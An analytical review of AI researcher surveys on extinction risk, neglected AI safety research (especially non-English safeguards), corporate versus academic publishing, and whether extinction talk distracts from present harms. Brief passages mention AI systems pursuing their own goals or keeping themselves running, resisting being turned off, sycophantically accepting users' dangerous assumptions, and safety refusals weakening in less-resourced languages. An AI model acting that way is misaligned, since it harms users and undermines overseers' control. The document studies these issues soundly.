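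AI Impacts also claims a much higher response rate than O'Donovan and colleagues, 15 percent in 2023 compared with 4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report their own rate as 7.6 percent. All three figures are correct, but they are based on different definitions of a response. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, of whom 7.6 percent started the survey, about 5.3 percent completed it and 4.3 percent were included in the analysis. AI Impacts' 15 percent includes everyone who answered at least one question.

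The fairest comparison is of completion rates, which were 14 percent for AI Impacts' 2023 survey and 5.3 percent for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. AI Impacts had a smaller advantage in 2024, when its analysis included about 8 percent of the people it invited.

A low response rate is a problem only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts did more to prevent and check for this bias. It offered payment, described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", and compared the people who replied in 2023 with many who hadn't. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and report no such comparison. AI Impacts criticised them for excluding a fifth of the completed surveys and for not making clear whom they had invited. O'Donovan and colleagues' 2026 paper answers much of this criticism by describing the list of authors and explaining that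 they kept only surveys from people who had ticked a consent box.

Critics of AI Impacts often suspect that people who fear extinction were more likely to take part in its surveys. The group's best evidence against this comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people. In 2023, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. They are unlikely to have taken part because of a strong interest in the subject.

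AI Impacts has a weaker case on what the number means. Grace acknowledges that researchers may have been thinking more of disempowerment than of literal extinction. Yet headlines about the 2023 survey said that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. Grace also cites a study in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". She doubts that this effect would hold up in other surveys.

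### Are sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers another explanation for the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their knowledge of several AI safety ideas and their agreement with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

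Many of the researchers surveyed didn't know the ideas behind these narratives. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. (The paper's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or well.) People who knew such ideas tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

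Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, so better communication should reduce it. Although he calls the link strong, the correlations between knowing the ideas and playing down the risk are only between 0.1 and 0.3 in size. Even the largest accounts for only 9 percent of the variation (0.3 squared). Knowing the ideas also had almost no relation to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Overall, 77 percent thought they should.

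The link could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Or it could reflect membership of the AI safety community. About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and they would probably both know the vocabulary and be worried. Recalculating the correlations without them would show how much of the link they account for.

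The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. A sceptic could reverse Field's argument and say that their fear comes from not knowing how the technology works, but the evidence for that claim is no better than for Field's.

Field also ran an experiment relevant to his explanation. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of three short warnings about technology or a short news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds as soon as they saw the arguments. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, and reading a short passage is a poor substitute for knowing a research area.

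AI Impacts' much larger survey also suggests that unfamiliarity has only a small effect on concern. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities of extinction than those who had hardly thought about them. The gap would probably be bigger if unfamiliarity were the main cause of low concern, although thinking about a subject isn't the same as reading the research on it.

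### Does country of work matter?

These surveys don't establish whether researchers' priorities depend on the country they work in. O'Donovan and colleagues recorded each researcher's country but didn't break down the worries by country. They only compared researchers in Britain with the rest, and found no substantial differences on any major issue.

In 2023, AI Impacts compared respondents by the region where they had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected highly capable AI sooner and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment than respondents as a whole. They were also less likely to reply, so the survey probably understated concern slightly. The medians for people who had studied in the United States and Europe were also at least 5 percent. These results are evidence against the idea that fear of extinction is peculiarly Western. The comparison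 is weaker evidence about how views vary by country of work, since someone who studied in Beijing or Delhi may now work in California.

Opinions can also vary widely within one region. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the risk that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at the same Swedish university put it at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the risk was low, and some said nobody knows enough to give a number.

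Researchers' views differ somewhat by employer. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 7 percent of researchers at companies worried most about hype, compared with 4 percent elsewhere, and almost none named environmental harm. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading AI companies that this automation would lead to explosive progress. Staff may be less sceptical because of what they see at work, or less sceptical people may be more likely to join these companies. AI Impacts probably surveys too few of these staff, because their companies publish less and less at the conferences it recruits from.

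Gender mattered for at least one worry. Eight percent of women named bias, compared with 4 percent of men.

The samples from poorer countries are too small for a good comparison. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 714 respondents worked in 47 low- and middle-income countries, but 60 percent of them were in China or India. The other 45 countries had about 286 respondents, or roughly six each. If those respondents had named existential risk as often as everyone else, about ten of them would have named it. The Delphi panel had about 57 experts from outside Europe and North America, too few to represent most of the world even after reweighting the answers by region.

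O'Donovan and colleagues also offered their survey only in English, to people who had published in English, which excluded researchers in Dakar or São Paulo who write only in French or Portuguese. The researchers they reached in those cities probably read many of the same papers as their colleagues in London or San Francisco, and may hope to publish at the same conferences. Recruiting only in English therefore probably makes countries look more alike than they are, especially where only a small minority of researchers publish in English.

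## Which failure modes get little study, and does authorship explain the gaps?

A failure mode doesn't need many papers if it is rare, mild or affects few people. To call it neglected, we need a baseline that independently measures how much attention it deserves. Recorded incidents, expert ratings of severity and the number of people exposed can serve as baselines, but different baselines often reveal different gaps.

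### Neglected compared with what?

Incident records are the least speculative baseline because they document harm that has already happened, but they depend heavily on press coverage. Ilan Strauss and colleagues observe in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that companies keep detailed records of how their systems behave, while independent researchers have to study incidents after they reach the news. Public incident databases will therefore omit much of what journalists don't report.

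Compiling incidents from English-language news probably hides many failures outside English-speaking countries. In the 27-country study of English-language news described earlier, North American outlets supplied about 12 times as many articles as African ones, although Africa has more than twice as many people. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which a language model answering in Hausa described toxic local products as safe for people. If someone in northern Nigeria followed such advice and fell ill, a radio station might report it in Hausa, or nobody might connect the illness with the chatbot. A count based on English-language news would miss the case either way. The number of missing cases is unknown, so researchers can't correct the count by scaling up the African figures.

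A simple count also gives a wrongly refused loan the same weight as the six-hour hospital outage in the first section, and it leaves out catastrophes that haven't happened.

Expert ratings can cover future harm and allow for severity, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the Delphi ratings in the previous section summarise what experts believe, not how often harm occurs. The experts rated a fixed list of 24 risks, so a failure outside the list has no rating. The list included AI welfare, the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, but the severity scale had no entry for harm to an AI system. Experts found AI welfare hard to rate, and Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

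The number of people exposed is a useful baseline for failures that affect some groups more than others, such as speakers of a particular language. It doesn't measure how badly each person suffers. It also can't rank extinction scenarios, since everyone alive is exposed to all of them, however unlikely they are. Exposed people are also hard to count, because many Hausa speakers never use a chatbot, while a hospital patient may depend on an AI system without knowing it.

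### What 74 lists of risks cover

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) compiled *The AI risk repository* to find out which risks people write about. They collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (documents that list or classify AI risks) and sorted them into the 24 categories that the Delphi experts rated. All five core researchers on the Delphi study also worked on the repository, so the ratings are not a fully independent check on its coverage.

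The average framework covers 8 of the 24 categories, and the broadest covers 20. Only two frameworks, or 3 percent, include AI welfare. About 7 percent include multi-agent risks, in which several AI systems collude, conflict or trigger failures in one another.

The March 2025 version of Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) covers 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63 percent of the frameworks, loss of privacy in 59 percent, weapons and cyberattacks in 57 percent, unreliable systems in 56 percent, and AI that pursues its own goals in 48 percent. That last category would probably have come first if a few people worried about extinction had set the agenda for these lists.

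The few frameworks that mention a category may still cover it in detail. Multi-agent risks made up 3 percent of all risks and appeared in 5 percent of the frameworks, or roughly 16 entries per document across three documents. Discrimination had about two entries per document across some 40 documents.

These figures measure what general lists include, not what researchers study. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single type of risk, a single industry or a single location, and everything not in English. A long report on AI welfare wouldn't count, and neither would a list of AI risks in Kenya. Excluding documents about a single location is a particular problem for questions about authorship, because people in countries that the best-known narratives overlook may well write about their own country.

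Multi-agent risks are probably rare in the lists because they are new. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, the first edition of the repository had 23 categories in 2024, and multi-agent risks became the 24th later. Few people used several AI agents together when most of the frameworks came out. AI welfare is hard to study because nobody has an agreed way to tell whether an AI system can suffer. Both explanations seem more likely than the authors' nationality, but they are guesses. The published results break coverage down by type of risk, not by the authors' country or employer, so they can't show whether different authors would have filled these gaps.

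### Are the most severe risks thinly covered?

The table compares the five risks that the Delphi experts rated most severe with their coverage in the March 2025 edition.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Share of frameworks | Rank by coverage, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 25% | 19th |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 21% | 20th |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 57% | 3rd |
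| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 41% | joint 7th |
| False information | 3.44 | 37% | joint 11th |

Competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and states to release AI systems before they are safe, seems to get little coverage. Part of the reason may be that it isn't strictly a failure mode. A race makes other failures more likely, so someone listing harms could reasonably list those failures and leave out the race. Coverage has also risen. MIT CSAIL reported that 12 percent of the frameworks in the first edition included competitive dynamics, or about five of 43. By March 2025, about 14 of 65 did. If the researchers didn't reclassify the older documents, about nine of the 22 frameworks added in between included it.

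The figure for dangerous capabilities is low partly because of how the risks were sorted. Slattery and colleagues placed each risk in the single category that fitted best, and Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons. Weapons have very good coverage, so that category probably includes some of the entries missing from dangerous capabilities.

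Power centralisation gets above-average coverage for a category in these frameworks, at 41 percent, but it does worse in governance documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's researchers used a language model to compare about 1,000 laws, proposals and other governance documents with the same 24 categories. The five categories that the fewest documents covered were power centralisation, environmental harm, economic and cultural devaluation, multi-agent risks and AI welfare. Security flaws, privacy, unreliability, opaque systems and poor governance had the widest coverage.

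Most of those documents are American proposals in English, so they don't represent governments in general. The language model also tended to record coverage wherever a document used governance vocabulary, which may have inflated the result for poor governance. The researchers suggest that policymakers cover risks that fit existing legal concepts. A regulator can require a company to fix a security flaw, but there is no comparable standard for how much power is too much. That explanation resembles the one for the EU's shorter list of binding duties. Governments may also prefer not to discuss concentrated power when they hope to benefit from it, and the counts are compatible with both explanations.

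### Less narrow than its reputation

A count of lists can't show what researchers work on. Before their comparison of ethics and safety papers, described earlier, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed safety research on its own in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They were responding to the common view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. In a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, they found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems, such as making models resistant to hostile inputs and explaining how they reach their answers. They see this work as a continuation of older safety engineering, like that in aviation and medicine.

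Some apparent gaps are therefore in the best-known narratives, not in the research. A reader who knew AI safety only from *AI 2027* would conclude that the field neglects ordinary unreliability, which is one of its largest subjects. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's emphasis on peer-reviewed work makes the field look more conventional, because much of the writing on extinction appears on forums and company websites. A broad field can also still neglect particular failure modes.

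### Safety in languages other than English

The best-documented hole is linguistic. Chatbots answer in dozens of languages, but researchers have designed and tested most of their safeguards in English.

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at the main language-processing conferences and workshops. English-only papers were the largest group in 2020, and their lead grew from 5 papers to 83 by 2024. Even Chinese received only about a tenth as much attention as English.

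The growing lead may overstate the problem, because the whole field grew. Suppose there were 10 English papers and 5 others in the first year, and 166 English papers and 83 others in the last. The lead would have grown from 5 to 83, while the English share stayed at two thirds. Yong and colleagues also chose papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, which would miss research on hate speech or toxic language that uses neither word, some of it in other languages. The tenfold difference between English and Chinese is still too large for these problems to explain fully.

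They also found that in 50.6 percent of the English-only papers, the authors never stated which language they had studied, presumably because they thought it was obvious. Researchers who tested safeguards only in Swahili would almost certainly say so in the title. The omission is close to what Sandra Harding meant by an assumption that a whole research community shares, since peer review evidently didn't catch it.

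Safety data in languages other than English is also scarce. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. This is a clear gap by the exposure baseline, since most people in the world don't speak English.

Many African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than languages in other multilingual regions, according to an August 2026 review by Lemofouet and colleagues. They reviewed safety work on low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few datasets, and kept 50 of about 1,500 papers. They searched for Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic by name but no other African language, so they may have missed some work on the rest. They also report that benchmarks translated from English represent local harms poorly. A translated test can check whether a model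 will discuss a danger familiar in the United States, but it won't include a toxic product sold only in West African markets.

### Do safeguards actually weaken?

In an early test of widely used models, *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that safeguards learned in English gave some protection in other languages, but models still gave more unsafe answers in those languages than in English. This makes the smaller number of papers on other languages more of a concern.

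Krasnodębska and colleagues have newer and more detailed results for 12 European languages. They sent 1,400 harmful requests in each language to two sizes of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). They also took versions of both models that no longer refused such requests and retrained them to refuse, with examples either in English alone or in all 12 languages. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

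| Model | Safety training | Six better-resourced languages | Six less-resourced languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Meta's own | 2.0% | 18.5% |
| 8 billion | English only | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 8 billion | All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| 70 billion | Meta's own | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| 70 billion | English only | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| 70 billion | All 12 languages | 0.2% | 0.8% |

With Meta's own safety training, the smaller model was about nine times as likely to give a harmful answer in the less-resourced languages, and the larger model was less than three times as likely. The amount of text available for a language doesn't fully explain the difference, because the smaller model did about as well in Polish, which counted as less-resourced, as it did in Spanish.

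Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English is not enough. Their results for the larger model support this, but for the smaller one, English-only training worked better in the less-resourced languages than training in all 12. They write that the 12-language training gave the lowest overall rates for both models, but by their own figures this is wrong for the smaller one. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because the 12-language set had 12 times as many examples, and some of the larger model's improvement could come from seeing more examples, whatever their language.

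Software also generated the requests separately in each language and judged the answers, so some of the differences could come from uneven questions or uneven judging. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests in languages a model writes badly can confuse unsafe answers with poor grammar. That confusion could make the gap between languages look larger or smaller than it is. According to the same paper, most multilingual benchmarks check only whether a model refuses, and miss conversations in which it goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. These benchmarks therefore undercount failures in every language.

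Both Llama models date from 2024 and are far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026. The results show that safeguards can weaken across languages, but the size of the gap may be quite different in today's best models.

### Why have researchers neglected other languages?

Two studies help explain why safeguards fail, but neither shows why so few people worked on the problem. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute weak safeguards to uneven training text, too few examples of the answers native speakers prefer, safety training that transfers poorly, and tests that don't account for local culture. Krasnodębska and colleagues' retraining experiment is good evidence that the choice of training examples changes how often a model fails, though it can't separate the effect of the examples' language from the effect of their number.

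Lack of data probably explains a large part of these gaps. A researcher who studies English can download a hundred datasets and compare her results with other people's, while one who studies Hausa may have to build the test first. Creating data costs money, but Krasnodębska and colleagues produced nearly 2,900 training examples per language largely with software, so a lack of money is a weak excuse for neglecting Czech or Latvian. Their method does require good machine translation and a model that writes the language well, and many African languages have neither.

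Lack of access to secret systems explains little of this gap. Anyone can send a public chatbot a question in Yoruba, and Krasnodębska and colleagues worked with models that are free to download. Low severity is also a poor explanation, because if a safeguard fails in one language, anyone who can use that language can get past it, wherever they live.

The case that authorship explains the gaps is mixed. Most of Lemofouet's co-authors have ties to Africa, and seven of the paper's 12 authors list an African institution. Krasnodębska works at a research institute in Warsaw and built on an earlier method designed for Polish. People who speak a language are more likely to notice when a chatbot is unsafe in it and are better able to judge its answers. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a content filter for Singapore that used local categories of harm and the local mix of English and other languages.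 It outperformed commercial filters across 17 benchmarks, and its developers found that training data that was simply translated made it worse.

Even there, the difference could have come from local data rather than local authors, since an outside team could have hired Singaporeans to write and check the examples. Translation also sometimes works well. In another study in the review, translating a text into English before checking it for toxicity worked better than multilingual filters in most low-resource languages.

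Authors' country of work doesn't determine the language they study. In ETO's newest figures, Chinese institutions contributed to more than half as many safety articles as American ones. If researchers mostly studied their own country's language, Chinese would get far more than a tenth of the attention that English gets. The comparison is rough, because ETO counts much work that has nothing to do with language, but many researchers in China must be testing models in English. The datasets are mostly in English, and a paper that uses them is easier to compare with others and perhaps easier to publish. The review that drew attention to the gap came from Brown University in the United States and the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

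In the handful of papers considered here, some authors' backgrounds correlate with the languages they study. Shared habits and a shortage of data explain more of the overall gap. Authorship could still have contributed to both, if English-speaking researchers built the first datasets and everyone else then studied what those datasets covered.

### What company researchers publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss and colleagues, compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. Nearly all of the companies also have their headquarters in the United States, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the employer than most of the studies described so far.

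"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It used a language model to identify the 1,178 about safety and reliability, sorted these into eight groups, and divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Companies' most cited safety work was on alignment and on testing and evaluation, both of which mostly happen before a product's release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Safety papers made up a larger share of companies' output (16 percent) than of universities' (12 percent).

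In Slattery and colleagues' repository, by contrast, 62 percent of the risks arise after release and 13 percent before. But researchers can study later harms before release, just as car makers test brakes before selling a car, so this contrast doesn't by itself show neglect. The timing of research matters most for harms that tests can't reproduce, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot over several months.

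Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, and found them in about 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. The table's percentages are shares of each group's generative AI papers, calculated from their counts.

| Subject of the search | University papers | Company papers | Share of these papers about safety |
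|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) | 38% |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) | 18% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) | 55% |
| Persuasion, addiction and flattery | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) | 38% |
| Hiring and advertising | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) | 28% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) | 94% |

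Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these subjects, but by the paper's counts, universities neglect most of them nearly as much. If companies had written about them at the universities' rate, they would have published about 26 more papers in five years. Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, and about persuasion and audits at roughly the same rate.

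An author's employer seems to affect how often papers cover medicine, misinformation and finance. But only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the financial ones were about safety. The rest could be about anything that mentioned a hospital or a bank, including new products. Universities with medical schools will naturally produce more papers that contain the word "clinician". The difference in misinformation is the most convincing, though only eight of those papers came from companies.

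The pattern fits commercial incentives. A chatbot that invents facts annoys paying customers, so a company gains by solving the problem and publishing the solution. It would gain much less by studying whether its own chatbot spreads political falsehoods.

### Incentives, ideas or secrecy?

Strauss and colleagues offer several reasons for the gaps but didn't test them. One is legal risk, since a company's own study of how its product creates dependence could be used as evidence in court. Families have sued Character.ai over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and AI developers face nearly 30 copyright lawsuits.

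Lack of access is a strong explanation for the gap in university research, because researchers can't study how people use a commercial chatbot over time without the company's logs. Companies have the logs, so access can't explain why they publish so little about what happens after release. The remaining explanations are a lack of interest, a lack of incentive or a decision to keep the results private.

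The study counts publications, not research, so it can't show whether companies neglect a subject, such as how users become dependent on chatbots, or study it without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons. They also excluded system cards, the reports in which companies describe a model's tests and dangers when they release it. System cards discuss persuasion, one of the subjects that companies supposedly ignore.

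Their other explanation is ideological. They argue that alignment and evaluation research grew out of concern about existential risk, which directs attention to the model itself and away from the products built on it. If so, researchers' intellectual community would matter more than their employer. Non-profit groups that worry about extinction have no product to protect, so their publications would help to distinguish the effect of ideology from that of profit. If these groups wrote as little about misinformation and medicine as the companies do, profit would be a weaker explanation.

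The same scrutiny should apply to the critics, Strauss and colleagues, who work for the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council with money from three foundations. They recommend that companies disclose more data. Their affiliation doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and they publish the counts that weaken their conclusion. But the affiliation may help explain why they describe a difference between 4 and 6 percent as a failing of companies, when the more striking result is how little either group has published.

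## Does attention to extinction risk draw attention away from other harms?

Strauss and colleagues suspect that worry about extinction steers researchers away from the products people use. This is a version of an older complaint, usually called the distraction argument. Alex Hanna, research director at DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender made that argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft through management software, and accuse companies of justifying talk of extinction with pseudoscientific reports that misdirect regulators. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* adds that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets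 a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

The argument doesn't require extinction to be impossible. Its most persuasive version is that attention is scarce. Bareis and colleagues point out that politicians and the public have limited attention, so whatever they give to one possible future is unavailable for a present problem. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because marginalised communities have to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. Companies may also prefer questions about a future machine to questions about the one they sell. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender repeated that charge in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings draw attention away from environmental destruction and labour exploitation.

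The argument combines three claims: that talk of extinction makes the public care less about other harms, takes money and staff from work on them, and distracts lawmakers from them. A survey experiment can test the claim about public concern. Testing the claim about money and staff requires budget data and some evidence of what donors and researchers would otherwise have done. Testing the claim about lawmakers requires examining which laws passed and why others failed.

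### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group on existential risks, one on immediate harms and one on AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that they would sound alike.

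Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and a dash means the article reports no result.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (1,500 US, 1,500 UK) | Study 3 (4,800 people, US) |
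|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about extinction and, if anything, about immediate harms too. People in Study 3 also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

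The exception is the −0.42 in Study 2, which fits the distraction argument. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance. The effect did not reappear in the larger Study 3. But Study 3 had no British participants, and the article doesn't give separate results for the two countries in Study 2, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible.

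These ratings are an imperfect measure of distraction. People rated each harm separately, so they could become more worried about one without becoming less worried about another. The control group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about biased software. The first two studies included questions that came closer to measuring a trade-off, such as ranking the outcomes, but the article focuses on the ratings.

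*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from testing messages on 1,063 people. Concern rose when the messages were about nearby harms such as lost jobs and poor mental health. The paper argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. If so, these warnings are unlikely to have taken up much of the public's attention. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups that want to mobilise people, so they have a practical interest in which messages work.

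Some readers have overstated Hoes and Gilardi's results. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites them as proof that the whole claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

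A person can worry more about every harm at once, but a foundation has a limited budget and a parliament has limited time. The people who allocate that money and time also hear from advisers and lobbyists, and have been exposed to the debate for years. Responses to five headlines, shown once to Americans and Britons, are weak evidence of how these decision-makers behave, or of public opinion in Nigeria or Brazil.

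### Money and staff

Far more philanthropic money is available for catastrophic risk than for the best-known programme on AI's present effects. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, donated $409 million to AI safety in 2025. Funding from all the funders on Manifund's list totals about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough, because many of the figures are guesses and some money is counted twice. The 2026 total includes $1 billion that Coefficient has allocated to catastrophic risks of all kinds, not just AI.

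Ten American foundations have committed $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) puts the first pooled grants at just over $18 million, including $10 million set aside for a later open call. DAIR received $500,000. Coefficient made a single grant of $160 million in July 2026, 320 times the size of DAIR's.

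The true gap is probably smaller than the difference between these totals. Humanity AI is only one source of money for work on present harms, and universities pay many of the researchers who study bias and privacy. But Humanity AI also supports journalism and education, so not all of its money goes to research on harm.

Even a very large gap would be evidence of distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. That seems unlikely for the biggest donors. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. It argues that AI safety is underfunded by comparing the field with climate philanthropy, which received about $9–15 billion in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, gave 86 percent of its 2025 money to AI and 7 percent to biological risks, according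 to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. If these donors lost interest in AI takeover, they would probably move the money to pandemics or malaria rather than algorithmic fairness.

The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* supports this. It remarks that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had brought in little money from new donors. Public alarm about extinction therefore can't have drawn much money away from other causes, at least by the middle of 2026.

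The OpenAI Foundation is a more plausible case of competition. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026. The foundation's work on "AI resilience" covers AI's effects on young people and the safety of models, and the same staff could direct a grant to either. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of these grants, so outsiders couldn't tell how it was dividing the money.

Concern about extinction risk may divert researchers more easily than donors, because a computer science student can choose between studying bias and studying deception. But in Roytburg and Miller's conference data, papers purely about ethics were about as common as papers purely about safety. Ethics research had not collapsed, although the count included two conferences devoted to ethics. To measure diversion, someone would have to ask new safety researchers what they would have worked on instead.

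### Legislation

Bareis and colleagues give some evidence that extinction warnings reached politicians. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, almost word for word. The Center also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from models "not yet known to exist".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites decisions by Governor Gavin Newsom as evidence against the distraction argument. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because he thought its focus on the largest models overlooked smaller ones that could do as much damage. He also signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content.

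According to Swoboda and colleagues, the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms relies on four supposed effects of such talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, corporate messages about the future, and laws about the future. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would reduce attention to present harms. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias, for instance, may want companies to clean their training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

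One of these philosophers, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in AI development. This affiliation is a reason to check their examples, though the veto and the deepfake laws are public record.

Lawmakers continued to act on both kinds of harm in 2025. The US Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. In September, Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to the bill he had vetoed, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Concern about catastrophe evidently didn't stop California from regulating present harms in the same session.

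The EU's code of practice supports the critics' case better. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess the risk of loss of control, but they don't always have to assess discrimination. The AI Act deals with discrimination mainly through separate rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and lending, and those rules take effect later than the duties for general-purpose models.

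Fear of extinction is very unlikely to explain why the American government deleted misinformation and diversity from its official risk framework, because the administration that ordered the deletion also dismissed worries about AI safety. The deletion is therefore a poor example of extinction risk drawing attention away from other harms, although it removed attention from present harms more directly than anything in Europe.

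A single law can also address both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. A law requiring reports of serious incidents, for instance, would cover the hospital case in the first section whether officials blamed a careless contractor or an uncontrollable agent.

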